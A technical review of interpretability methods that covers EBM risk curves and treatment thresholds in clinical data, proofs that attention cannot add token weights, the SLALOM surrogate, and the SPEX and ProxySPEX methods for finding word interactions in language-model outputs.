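These patients are too few to include everyone whose missing value was replaced by 332, so this step is probably different from the one that Chang and colleagues explained. The proportion of 7,012 out of 10,000 depends on the limit for the loss, so it does not mean that the dip is 70% likely to be real. The sample also consists largely of models that only just meet that limit, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ellipsoid lies near its surface.

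Other conclusions hold throughout the set. On a diabetes dataset, blood glucose was the most important input in every good model. The set can also be used to check manual edits like those described in the previous section. When a user asked for a blood pressure curve that only falls, the method found one in the set. When the user wanted to remove a jump by raising the curve to its left, no good model matched, and the closest one kept a small jump.

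Confidence intervals measure only how much a curve would change if one repeated the same procedure on new data. Refitting the model to many resamples, as with the pneumonia model, gives an estimate but is slow. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) changes the algorithm so that it averages its trees instead of adding them. The errors of each curve then approach a normal distribution, so one can calculate intervals without resampling. The theory assumes that the true function is additive, that its curves have no sudden jumps, and that no region of the input space is nearly empty. Assuming no sudden jumps excludes the sharpest patterns that doctors might want to find.

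### Treatment thresholds

Treatment thresholds, which are often round numbers, can cause jumps in a risk curve. Suppose untreated patients have a 15% risk of death at a reading of 2.5 and a 25% risk at 3.5, and treatment brings the risk to 15% at any reading. If doctors treat only patients above 3.5, the observed risk rises to 25% at 3.5 and then drops to 15%. Patients between 2.5 and 3.5 would have benefited from earlier treatment.

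*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* searches for such patterns in three versions of the MIMIC database, which cover several decades at one hospital. For each step in a curve, it compares how well the model fits the data with the step and with a straight line in its place. It also looks for points where a rising risk starts to fall.

Several curves became smoother over time. In the oldest data, risk rose steeply between a BUN of 20 and 35 and then levelled off, but this rise is much smaller in the newer data. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 have also faded, while one at 80 remains. The blood sodium curve has kept its shape. Risk falls above 150 milliequivalents per litre, and patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145, although their condition is more dangerous without treatment.

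The sodium result is more convincing than a jump alone would be, because treatment records in the newest database show that doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the levels where the risk falls. For creatinine, another measure of kidney function, the risk is highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and then declines, while use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and again at 6. The rise at 6 fits the treatment explanation better than the one at 3, where the risk is still near its peak. Patients on long-term dialysis may also contribute to the decline, since they can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill.

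Thresholds inferred from the curve alone have less support. Chang and colleagues found dips in risk at blood pressures of about 175, 200 and 225, and attributed them to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these values. But their simulation also produced abrupt changes at 175 and 225, even though its true curve was smooth. The newer study uses 100 resamples to identify unreliable jumps, but it fits the same kind of trees each time, so it can fail to flag jumps that the algorithm itself tends to produce.

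Researchers also use such curves to look for the best time to treat. *Exploring the optimal age for total knee arthroplasty* trains EBMs to predict deaths, readmissions and repeat operations after knee replacement, to find the age at which surgery carries the least risk. Surgeons probably select patients differently at different ages, accepting only the fittest of the very old. A low point in the curve could therefore reflect this selection, even if every algorithm and every set of weights put it at the same age.

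## Sentiment classifiers: why transformers do not add up token weights

The medical models above were built to add one contribution per input. Many explanations of language models assume the same form, giving each word of a review a weight and treating the rating as the sum. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot compute such a sum exactly. The theorem does not show how far a transformer's output is from a sum on ordinary text.

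### Averaging instead of adding

The obstacle is attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens. Attention computes a score for each token, turns the scores into weights, and outputs a weighted average of the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the tokens:

αᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

attention output = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

The first formula is the softmax function, which makes the weights sum to 1 however many tokens there are.

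Suppose a review consists of the word "perfect" repeated k times. All k attention scores are equal, so each attention weight is 1/k, and the average of k copies of a vector is that same vector. The rest of the layer therefore receives the same input and produces the same output for one "perfect" as for ten. An additive model would add the token weight of "perfect" each time.

More layers do not help. After the first layer, every position again holds the same vector, whatever k is, so the argument applies to the next layer too. It also covers models with several attention heads and models like GPT-2, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Leemann and colleagues conclude that no choice of parameters makes a transformer equal to

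F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w₁(t₁) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

for all texts up to some maximum length of two or more tokens. The weight of a token may depend on its position, so the result covers GAMs as well as fixed word weights. The only exceptions are functions that are constant or depend on the first token alone. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) had already described the same obstacle in a counting task, where attention gave the same output however many cells of one colour a grid contained.

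### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on texts having different lengths. If every review had 15 tokens, a transformer could compute the exact sum of the token weights by attending equally to every token, averaging the weights and multiplying by 15.

The proof also leaves out positional embeddings, the numbers that models such as BERT add to each token's vector to mark its position. With these, a model can in principle tell one "perfect" from ten. Leemann and colleagues argue that this makes little practical difference, because the feed-forward network after attention would have to undo the softmax for every possible text. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, far beyond what a network with BERT's 3,072 hidden units could store.

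This argument overstates the difficulty. A sum is the average multiplied by the number of tokens, so the network needs only those two quantities and does not have to recognise each text separately. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies a related task, counting how often the last token of a text occurs in it. The paper proves that a single layer can undo the averaging if the width of its feed-forward network grows in proportion to the length of the text. This makes the network large for long texts, but the growth is not exponential.

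The proof also treats start tokens as ordinary tokens. BERT places a special marker before every text, so its input never consists only of copies of "perfect". Suppose the marker gets γ times the attention weight of an ordinary token and contributes a value of 0. For n ordinary tokens, attention then outputs

(w(t₁) + … + w(tₙ)) / (n + γ)

and multiplying by γ gives the sum divided by 1 + n/γ. With γ = 1,000, ten tokens that weigh 1.5 each produce 14.85 instead of 15.

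Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, prove that a layer of this kind can't count exactly with finite parameters if its output is a linear function of what attention returns, but that the error approaches zero as γ grows. Rounding then gives the right count, though the parameters have to grow with the maximum length. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, found that trained models with a start token could count nearly perfectly with a single hidden neuron, while softmax models without one needed at least as many hidden neurons as there were different tokens.

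The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a real BERT from adding up word weights to a good approximation. Whether it learns to do so is an empirical question.

### A dataset with known word weights

Leemann and colleagues tested this with BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and GPT-2, all from 2018 or 2019. They generated random texts from ten words with fixed weights, ranging from −1.5 for "worst" to +1.5 for "perfect", with 0 for words like "movie". The sum of the weights in a text was the logit of a positive label. A simple feed-forward network learned these sums well, but the transformers gave almost the same output however often "perfect" appeared, whether they had one layer or twelve.

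For example, a four-layer BERT gave 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst", −2.5 for "worst worst" and 0.0 for "worst perfect". An additive model that matches the first four outputs must give −2.6 for "worst perfect", because adding "perfect" as the second word does not change the output. (The paper's figure of +2.6 is for the opposite order, "perfect worst".) Averaging the outputs for "worst" and "perfect" gives −0.05.

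But these test texts were very different from the training data. The training texts had 15 words on average, and fewer than one in two million had only one or two. When lengths vary so little, averaging and adding are hard to tell apart. A model that outputs 15 times the average weight would predict the true sums in the training data with an R² of about 0.96. The transformers could therefore fit the training data well without learning what happens when a text doubles in length.

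### SLALOM: a value and an importance for each token

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that averages as attention does. The Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM, gives each token a value v and an importance s:

F(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

A token's value is the output for a text that contains only that token. Its importance determines how much it affects the output when the text contains other tokens. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word could override it.

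A transformer can represent any SLALOM exactly. Conversely, if a model is a SLALOM, one can recover all its scores with 2V − 1 queries, where V is the number of different tokens. The first V queries present each token alone and return the values. The others present pairs. For tokens A and B with different values, the share of the attention that goes to A is

g = (F(A, B) − F(B)) / (F(A) − F(B))

and the difference in importance, s(A) − s(B), is log(g/(1 − g)). (The paper's proof has the sign of this difference reversed.) If A alone gives 2, B alone gives −1 and the pair gives 1.25, then g = 2.25/3 = 0.75, so A has three times the weight of B. Two tokens with the same value reveal nothing as a pair, so each needs a partner with a different value. Adding the same number to every importance changes no output, which is why SLALOM fixes their sum.

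This minimal procedure is numerically unstable, so in practice Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM to thousands of altered texts. A fast version uses random pairs of tokens from the review. A more precise version uses copies of the review with up to five tokens removed.

SLALOM's output always lies between the lowest and highest token values in the text, so two mildly positive words can't add up to a strongly positive review. It also can't represent the four phrases from the start of this report. If "good" has a value of +2 and "bad" has a value of −2, "not" needs a value of −1 or less to give "not good" an output of −1, but a value of at least +1 to give "not bad" an output of +1. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM scores single tokens and does not cover the meaning of phrases.

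On new texts from the synthetic dataset, SLALOM matched the transformers' outputs better than fixed word weights did. Its mean squared error was 0.07 to 0.28, depending on the model and the number of layers, compared with 0.20 to 0.51 for the word weights. The paper doesn't report the variance of the outputs. If it was 5.6, like that of the true sums, the word weights had an R² of 0.91 to 0.96, and if it was half that, their R² was 0.82 to 0.93.

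A GAM with a separate weight for each word at each position had higher error than the plain word weights. The plain word weights are a special case of this GAM, so the extra error must come from the fitting, not from the limits of additive models.

### Not additive, but mostly main effects

A non-additive model can still have a very high additive share. Suppose a SLALOM has two equally important tokens, A with value 2 and B with value −1. SLALOM does not define an output for an empty text, so let that output be 0. Each token is independently present with probability 1/2.

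| Tokens present | Output | Best additive approximation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.125 |
| A | 2 | 1.875 |
| B | −1 | −1.125 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The model is not additive, because 2 − 1 is 1 and the output for the pair is 0.5. With inputs coded as +1 and −1, the constant is 0.375, the main effects are 0.875 for A and −0.625 for B, and the interaction is −0.125. The variance is

0.875² + 0.625² + 0.125² = 1.172

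of which the interaction contributes 0.0156, or about 1.3%. The additive share is 98.7%, and the best additive approximation is never off by more than 0.125.

For two equally important tokens with values a and b, the interaction's share is

(a + b)² / (3(a + b)² + 8(a − b)²)

The interaction's share is zero when the values cancel out and reaches its maximum of one third when they are equal. Two copies of "perfect" have equal values, so the output is the same with one or both and 0 with neither, as in an OR function. Unequal importance can also strengthen the interaction. If B in the table were important enough to determine the output for the pair, the interaction's share would be 17%.

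If the output for the empty text were 0.5 instead of 0, the four outputs in the table would be exactly additive.

Averaging is usually closer to additive for longer texts, because removing one word hardly changes the number of words in the average. For ten equally important words whose values average zero, main effects account for 86% of the variance under the same random removal. For 100 words, they account for 99%. Repetition makes averaging less additive. With ten copies of one word, the kind of text used to prove the theorem, the output changes only if all ten are removed, and main effects account for 10/1,023 of the variance, or about 1%. But all ten are removed in only one case out of 1,024, so there is hardly any variance.

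### Removing words from real reviews

Leemann and colleagues also trained the three models on film reviews from IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp. They removed up to ten random tokens from a review and used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. The more precise version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network.

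This is good evidence that SLALOM describes the models better than one weight per token does, but it doesn't measure their additive share. A 70% reduction could raise R² from 0.50 to 0.85 or from 0.95 to 0.985. Part of the gain may come from fitting SLALOM to texts with a few tokens removed, which resemble the test. Fitting a linear surrogate to the same texts would have separated the two effects.

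SLALOM had no such advantage in deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test removes the tokens an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's score for its original answer falls. An insertion test adds the same tokens to an empty text, and a lower result is better. SHAP ranks tokens by the Shapley values described earlier.

| Test, average over three models | SHAP | SLALOM, precise version | SLALOM, fast version |
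|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, deletion (higher is better) | 0.868 | 0.866 | 0.852 |
| IMDB, insertion (lower is better) | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| Yelp, deletion (higher is better) | 0.854 | 0.687 | 0.801 |
| Yelp, insertion (lower is better) | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

These tests use only the order of the tokens, so an explanation can do well even if it predicts the size of each change badly. SLALOM must also combine its two scores into one to produce a ranking. Leemann and colleagues rank tokens by v × exp(s), which they derive from the effect of slightly increasing a token's weight. But that effect is proportional to (v − F) × exp(s), where F is the output for the whole text, so the two rankings can differ. If two equally important words have values of 2 and 1, the output is 1.5, and removing the second word raises it to 2. The paper's formula still gives that word a positive score.

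SLALOM's scores can still expose weaknesses in a classifier. In a BERT model trained on film reviews, "somehow", "probably" and "surprised" had high importance and strongly negative values. Leemann and colleagues changed a review's classification from positive to negative with four small edits, which included adding some of these words but left the review's meaning essentially the same.

### Newer models

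Most of this evidence comes from small, old models. The IMDB classifiers had two layers and the Yelp classifiers had six. Leemann and colleagues also applied SLALOM to BLOOM, a model with 7.1 billion parameters. SLALOM's scores predicted which words human readers had marked as relevant about as well for BLOOM as for the smaller models. They show only example explanations for two versions of GPT-4. They report no fidelity figures for BLOOM or GPT-4, and no later study appears to have reported any.

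The activations of some newer models clearly encode repetition. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) asked five Llama and Qwen models how often a word occurred in a list of identical words. A linear function of the activations predicted the number well in all five, although three gave wrong answers. In those three, a late feed-forward block overwrote the correct count. The prompts also contained instructions, so they were not the uniform texts of the theorem, but such prompts are normal for a language model.

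Very long repetitions remain a problem. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that repeating the last token of a text once more changes the final activations less and less as the text grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. At some length the difference becomes too small for the computer's number format to represent. This is a weaker version of the theorem, but it allows for positional embeddings. It concerns texts much longer and more uniform than reviews.

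*Learning to Explain* (2025) compared four methods that give each token one score, including SHAP, with a surrogate that uses typical examples instead of token scores. The comparison covered four datasets, including IMDB, and four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The example-based surrogate did better on most measures of faithfulness, but the comparison did not include SLALOM.

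## Masked prompts: measuring the additive share of a language model's output

Hiding different sets of words in a single prompt makes the model a function of yes/no inputs, one per word. If each word is hidden at random, independently of the others, a definite share of the variance in the model's response to that prompt is additive. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *SPEX* on prompts of up to about 2,000 words. They also introduced the Spectral Explainer (SPEX), an algorithm that searches for the interactions behind the rest of the variance.

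### The masking function and its Fourier transform

Let a prompt have n parts, which can be words, sentences or image patches. For a set S of parts, f(S) is the model's output when a placeholder token replaces each part outside S. For a model that classifies film reviews, this output is the logit of "positive". For a model that generates an answer, it is the log-probability that the model, given the masked prompt, assigns to the answer it gave to the full prompt.

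Let sᵢ be +1 if part i is present and −1 if it is hidden. Every masking function has exactly one expansion of the form

f(S) = Σ F(T) × (product of sᵢ over the parts in T), summed over all sets T

with coefficients

F(T) = average of f(S) × (product of sᵢ over the parts in T), over all 2ⁿ sets S

This is the Fourier transform for yes/no inputs. It is also the effect coding from the first section, extended to n inputs. (Kang and colleagues give present parts the −1 instead, which reverses the sign of terms with an odd number of parts but leaves every variance the same.)

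Uniform random masking means tossing a fair coin for each part. Each sᵢ then averages zero, independently of the others, so each term of the expansion averages zero over any of its own inputs. Only the functional ANOVA terms satisfy that condition, so the Fourier terms and the fANOVA terms are the same. The product of the sᵢ is always +1 or −1, so a term's variance is simply F(T)², and

additive share = Σ F({i})² / Σ F(T)²

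where the lower sum runs over all sets except the empty one.

The additive share is also the highest R² that an additive surrogate can reach, as noted earlier, and the Fourier form shows why. With a constant G(∅) and one coefficient G({i}) per part, the surrogate has an average squared error of

(F(∅) − G(∅))² + Σ (F({i}) − G({i}))² + Σ F(T)² over all sets of two or more parts

The surrogate has no influence on the last sum, and the other two pieces vanish when its coefficients equal the Fourier coefficients.

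Kang and colleagues give the example of a review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". In an invented illustration, the logit of "positive" is +3 with both "never" and "fails", −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails", and +1 with neither. The main effects are then ±0.75 for "never" and ±0.25 for "fails", the interaction is ±1.75, and the additive share is 17%. Both words have positive main effects, although either one without the other makes the review negative. Kang and colleagues say that methods that give each word one score credit both words with positive sentiment in this sentence.

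### Estimating the share from a sample of masks

An additive surrogate fitted to a sample of masks has an R² over all masks that is at most the additive share. The shortfall is the sum of the squared errors in its coefficients divided by the total variance.

Some of this error comes from sampling. Interactions act as noise when fitting an additive surrogate, so ordinary least squares with n words and N masks loses about (n/N) × (1 − additive share). For 300 words and an additive share of 60%, the loss is 0.3 percentage points with 35,000 masks and 4 points with 3,000.

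Regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, reduces the sampling error but pulls the coefficients towards zero. Shrinking all of them by 10% removes only 1% of the additive share. The LASSO, a common form of regularisation, sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, which loses the combined variance of all the words it drops, and this can be large in a long review.

The surrogate must also be fitted to the same masks it is tested on. Shapley values, for example, have to add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and the fully masked prompt, so they can predict its outputs on half-masked prompts very badly. On the longest reviews, SHAP had an average R² of −17. Beating SHAP by a wide margin is therefore weak evidence of interactions, and the fair comparison is with a least-squares additive fit.

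### How SPEX finds interactions

A prompt of 1,000 words contains about 8 trillion sets of five words, too many to test one by one. SPEX relies on most coefficients being close to zero and the large ones belonging to small sets. Its method comes from error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over noisy lines.

First, SPEX gives every word a random code of eight binary digits and runs the model on 256 masks, one for each possible eight-digit selector. A word is present in a mask if the number of positions where its code and the selector both have a 1 is odd. The Fourier transform of these 256 outputs has only 256 values, so each value combines the coefficients of many sets of words, which engineers call aliasing. Two sets share a value if their words' codes combine to the same eight digits, where a combined digit is 1 if an odd number of the words in the set have a 1 in that position.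 Since few coefficients are large, many of the 256 values contain just one large coefficient.

To find which set that large coefficient belongs to, SPEX runs the 256 masks again with some words flipped, so that present words become hidden and hidden words become present. This reverses the coefficient's sign if its set contains an odd number of flipped words. If the set were always a single word, ten such rounds would be enough to identify it among 1,000. One would number the words in binary and, in each round, flip every word with a 1 at one particular digit. The sign would change only in the rounds where the word's own digit is 1, which would reveal its full number.

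This scheme can confuse a pair of words with a single word. Words 3 and 5, numbered 011 and 101, together produce the same sign changes as word 6, numbered 110. SPEX therefore chooses the flips using a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code that gives every set of up to five words its own pattern. The code can still identify a set when some signs are wrong, as long as the number of words plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. For example, it can identify a pair when noise has corrupted three signs.

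Finally, SPEX repeats this procedure with three independent sets of word codes. Two large coefficients that collide under one set usually don't collide under another. Whenever SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts it from every value that contains it. This often leaves another coefficient on its own, so SPEX then looks for more. This process, known as message passing, continues until SPEX finds no new coefficients.

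For the longest prompts, the procedure needs 55 rounds with flips and one without, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs of the model. The number of runs grows only logarithmically with prompt length, but this is still a lot of computation to explain one answer.

### How additive the outputs are

Kang and colleagues tested three tasks. DistilBERT classified film reviews. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and from DROP, which require operations such as counting or addition on facts from a paragraph. The inputs were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two tasks. The table's main-effects column gives the R² of a regularised additive surrogate fitted to uniformly random masks, averaged over prompts. This average should be close to the additive share but slightly below it.

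| Task | Inputs per prompt | R², main effects only | R², SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 128–255 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Main effects explain most of the variance for reviews, but usually less than half for questions. The paper's headline figure is a gain in faithfulness of up to about 20% over methods without interactions. This matches the result for the longest reviews, where including interactions raises R² from 0.59 to 0.71. On short HotpotQA prompts, including interactions more than doubles R².

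For the shortest prompts, Kang and colleagues also fitted surrogates with all terms up to order two, three and four. The differences between their R² values give the share of each order:

| Order | Film reviews, 8–15 words | HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 38% |
| 2 | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 4 | 1% | 7% |
| 5 or more, and fitting error | about 0% | 16% |

A GA2M-style explanation, which includes only main effects and pairwise interactions, would therefore capture nearly all of the variance for a short review but miss over a third of it for a short HotpotQA prompt.

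The review classifier becomes less additive as reviews get longer, although attention's averaging should usually make it more additive. One possible reason is saturation. Suppose a model adds up many small word weights but outputs only the sign of the sum. Under random masking the sum is roughly normal, and its correlation with its own sign is at most √(2/π), or 0.80. The additive share is therefore at most 2/π, or 64%, even though the words never combine in any meaningful way. Real logits are less abrupt than a sign, and nobody has checked how much of the non-additive share arises this way, but a share of about 60% does not prove that the classifier represents the meanings of phrases.

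### ProxySPEX: letting decision trees search

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a set of words with a large coefficient tends to contain smaller sets with large coefficients.

ProxySPEX draws masks uniformly at random, runs the model on each, and trains boosted decision trees to predict the outputs. Trees suit hierarchical functions because they build interactions one word at a time, splitting first on "fails" and then, within one branch, on "never". The algorithm then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, which requires no further runs of the model. At each split on word i, if the two branches have the expansions P (word present) and H (word hidden), the expansion for the whole is

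(P + H)/2 + sᵢ × (P − H)/2

For a tree that outputs 1 only if both words are present, the inner split gives ½ + ½s₂ and the other branch gives 0. The formula then gives ¼ + ¼s₁ + ¼s₂ + ¼s₁s₂, the same decomposition of AND as before. ProxySPEX adds the expansions of all its trees, keeps the largest coefficients and, if it helps, refits them by regression.

To test for hierarchy, Butler and colleagues took the largest coefficients for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. For each coefficient, they removed one word or image patch at a time from its set and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, it was more than 80% of the time. SPEX, which found these coefficients, doesn't favor hierarchical sets, so the result isn't built into the method.

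The 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because removing the only word from a single-word set leaves the empty set, which is almost always on the list. If 60 of the 100 largest coefficients belonged to single words, only half of the other 40 would need to pass for the overall rate to reach 80%. The result of a stricter test is more convincing. Nearly all the sets could be built up one word at a time with every intermediate set also on the list.

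The comparison with additive surrogates covered four datasets:

- **Film reviews:** 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words, with DistilBERT.
- **HotpotQA:** 50 prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, with a Llama model.
- **DROP:** 50 prompts of 256 to 512 words, with a Llama model.
- **MS-COCO:** 50 captioned images with 60 to 85 words and patches, with CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

The paper's main text names 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but its appendix names the 3-billion-parameter one. ProxySPEX reached an R² about 15% to 25% higher than the LASSO on average, depending on the number of masks. ProxySPEX kept improving with more masks, while the LASSO levelled off, as it must once its R² nears the additive share.

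For reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. It was only about three times faster for reviews and five times faster for captioned images, because fitting the trees also takes time. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set of trees.

However, the trees can miss interactions between words that have no main effects. If two such words interact like XOR, splitting on either one alone does not improve the prediction, so a tree has no basis for starting with either. Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees perform poorly in a simulation with ten random five-way interactions and no lower-order terms. In such a case, the coefficients describe the trees and may misrepresent the language model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces a successor, ProxySHAP, that partly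 corrects for this by also estimating the interactions in the trees' remaining errors. The correction helps when there are enough masks to estimate it well.

### Three sentences that answer a question

One HotpotQA prompt had 128 sentences, and human annotators had marked three of them as necessary for the answer. SPEX ranked these three as the strongest three-way interaction. Three sentences picked at random would match the annotators' choice with a probability of 1 in 341,376.

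A simplified version shows what such a result means. Let the output be 1 if all three sentences are present and 0 otherwise. Its Fourier expansion is

⅛ × (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)(1 + s₃)

which multiplies out to eight terms with a coefficient of ⅛ each. Apart from the constant, there are three main effects, three pairs and one triple, all equally strong. The additive share is 3/7, or 43%, and the three-way term accounts for only 1/7, or 14%. "The model needs all three sentences" is a single fact, but the decomposition spreads it over seven terms. Someone who ranked all the terms together would see three individually useful sentences long before noticing that none of them is any use without the others.

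The same arithmetic could explain the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues found. When a model's output changes only if several words are all present, every subset of those words gets a coefficient of the same size. A hierarchical list is therefore not evidence that the smaller sets have effects of their own.

Kang and colleagues also compared the ten strongest interactions for each question with the human annotations, and SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than other interaction methods. The score is the average fraction of an interaction's sentences that annotators had marked. An interaction of order one gets the maximum score if its only sentence was marked, so a method can score well without finding any combination of sentences. Sanchez and Yu (2026) make a related criticism in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, where they argue that the annotators marked a flat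 set of sentences, which can't confirm any particular logical relation between them. Yu also co-wrote *SPEX*.

### The altered trolley problem

In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. Kang and colleagues removed the dilemma by having the trolley head away from the five people. In their version, pulling the lever might strain the reader, who has not stretched yet. The model has to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The sensible answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

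Kang and colleagues masked words in the puzzle and measured the gap between the log-probabilities of "true" and "false". In the SHAP results, the two occurrences of "trolley" made the largest contributions towards the wrong answer. SPEX instead found a strong negative interaction between four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle, which has the same key words.

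The two explanations make different predictions, which Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* by rewriting the puzzle. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is better evidence than a high R² because the rewritten puzzle is ordinary English rather than text with missing words. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would strengthen the evidence further by showing whether the model's mistake really depends on all four words.

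Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also failed, but for different reasons, answering correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative main effects to many words in the sentence about stretching, and found a three-way interaction between "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%, even though it contains another reason not to pull the lever.

### Half-masked text is unnatural

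Tossing a coin for each word hides about half of the words. For a 300-word review, 95% of the masks leave between 133 and 167 words visible, so the decomposition describes how the model responds to text with many words missing. The full review is only one of the 2³⁰⁰ possible masks, so it has practically no influence on the result.

This affects the additive share, which for AND functions rises when the inputs are present more often. For the output that needs all three sentences, the share is 43% when each sentence is present half the time and 90% when each is present nine times out of ten. The low shares for HotpotQA may therefore partly reflect how many sentences the experiment hides. Hiding fewer would better describe the model's behaviour on prompts close to the real one, but would make interactions harder to find, since two particular sentences would rarely be missing together.

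The replacement chosen for a hidden word also affects which interactions appear. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested this in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, using small networks they had trained to perfect accuracy on artificial languages, so they knew which symbols had to interact. In one language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same. In another, two kinds of bracket have to match. Their score is 1 if a method always ranks the right pair first and about 0.5 if it ranks pairs at random.

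An interaction measure based on Shapley values scored 0.70 on the first language and 0.56 on the second when hidden symbols were replaced with blank (all-zero) vectors. It scored 1.00 and 0.92 when they were replaced with symbols from other valid strings. On the bracket language, it also scored 1.00 when every hidden bracket was swapped for the other kind, and 0.99 when the replacements were drawn from their distribution given the visible symbols. The networks had learned the rules in every case, so the lower scores were due to the masking.

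The result did not hold for English. Jumelet and Zuidema trained RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on in the sentence's grammar. Blank vectors now gave the highest score, 0.75, compared with 0.71 for random words and 0.67 for padding tokens. A strong interaction between two other words isn't necessarily an error, because nobody knows which interactions RoBERTa uses. But the reversal means a replacement that works on a toy language may not be the best one for a real model.

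SPEX and ProxySPEX replace masked words with one fixed placeholder. Their results for a prompt hold exactly for that placeholder and masking rate. They are evidence about ordinary text only if someone also confirms them there, as with the synonyms in the trolley problem.

### Are there really only a few interactions?

Both algorithms can fail if a function has many interactions of similar strength. Their R² on new masks measures how well the sparsity assumption holds for a given prompt. For the longest prompts in each task, SPEX had an average R² between 0.55 and 0.71, so 29% to 45% of the variance came from terms it missed or misestimated.

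Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that sparsity is to be expected. Its members work with Möbius coefficients, which measure what a set of words contributes beyond all its smaller subsets. In Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, they prove that a network can have only a limited number of strong interactions under three conditions:

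1. There are no interactions above some order.
2. The model's average confidence never falls as more words become visible.
3. Its confidence does not collapse too quickly as words disappear.

The proof makes no assumptions about the network's architecture, but the limit becomes much looser if positive and negative interactions of the same order nearly cancel.

Ren and colleagues chose ten words in each of 1,000 sentences and ran three language models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, on all 1,024 ways of masking those words. On average, only 29 to 51 interactions per sentence were at least 5% as strong as the strongest one. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The remaining sentences had more strong interactions, but still few, so sparsity doesn't seem to depend on the proof's conditions holding exactly.

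This supports the assumption behind SPEX only indirectly, because counting strong interactions ignores the combined weight of nearly a thousand weak ones, and a function can be sparse in one expansion but not in another. The example with three necessary sentences has one nonzero Möbius coefficient but seven non-constant Fourier terms. A function that depends on whether the number of visible words is odd or even has one Fourier term but a nonzero Möbius coefficient for every set of words.

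The two expansions also differ in their sensitivity to noise. A Möbius coefficient for k words adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so its noise variance is 2ᵏ times that of a single output, or about a thousand times for ten words. A Fourier coefficient is an average of outputs, so the noise tends to cancel out. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier transform partly for this reason.

The difference complicates a recent result from the same group. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked interactions while fine-tuning (further training) Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used both AND and OR interactions, which avoids representing one OR as many ANDs, and usually found 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. Within roughly the first 1,000 steps, fine-tuning mostly removed interactions and added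 few reliable ones. The removed interactions tended to be high-order, to cancel one another out, and to be absent from other models. Longer training added new interactions of the same kind while the gap between training and test error grew.

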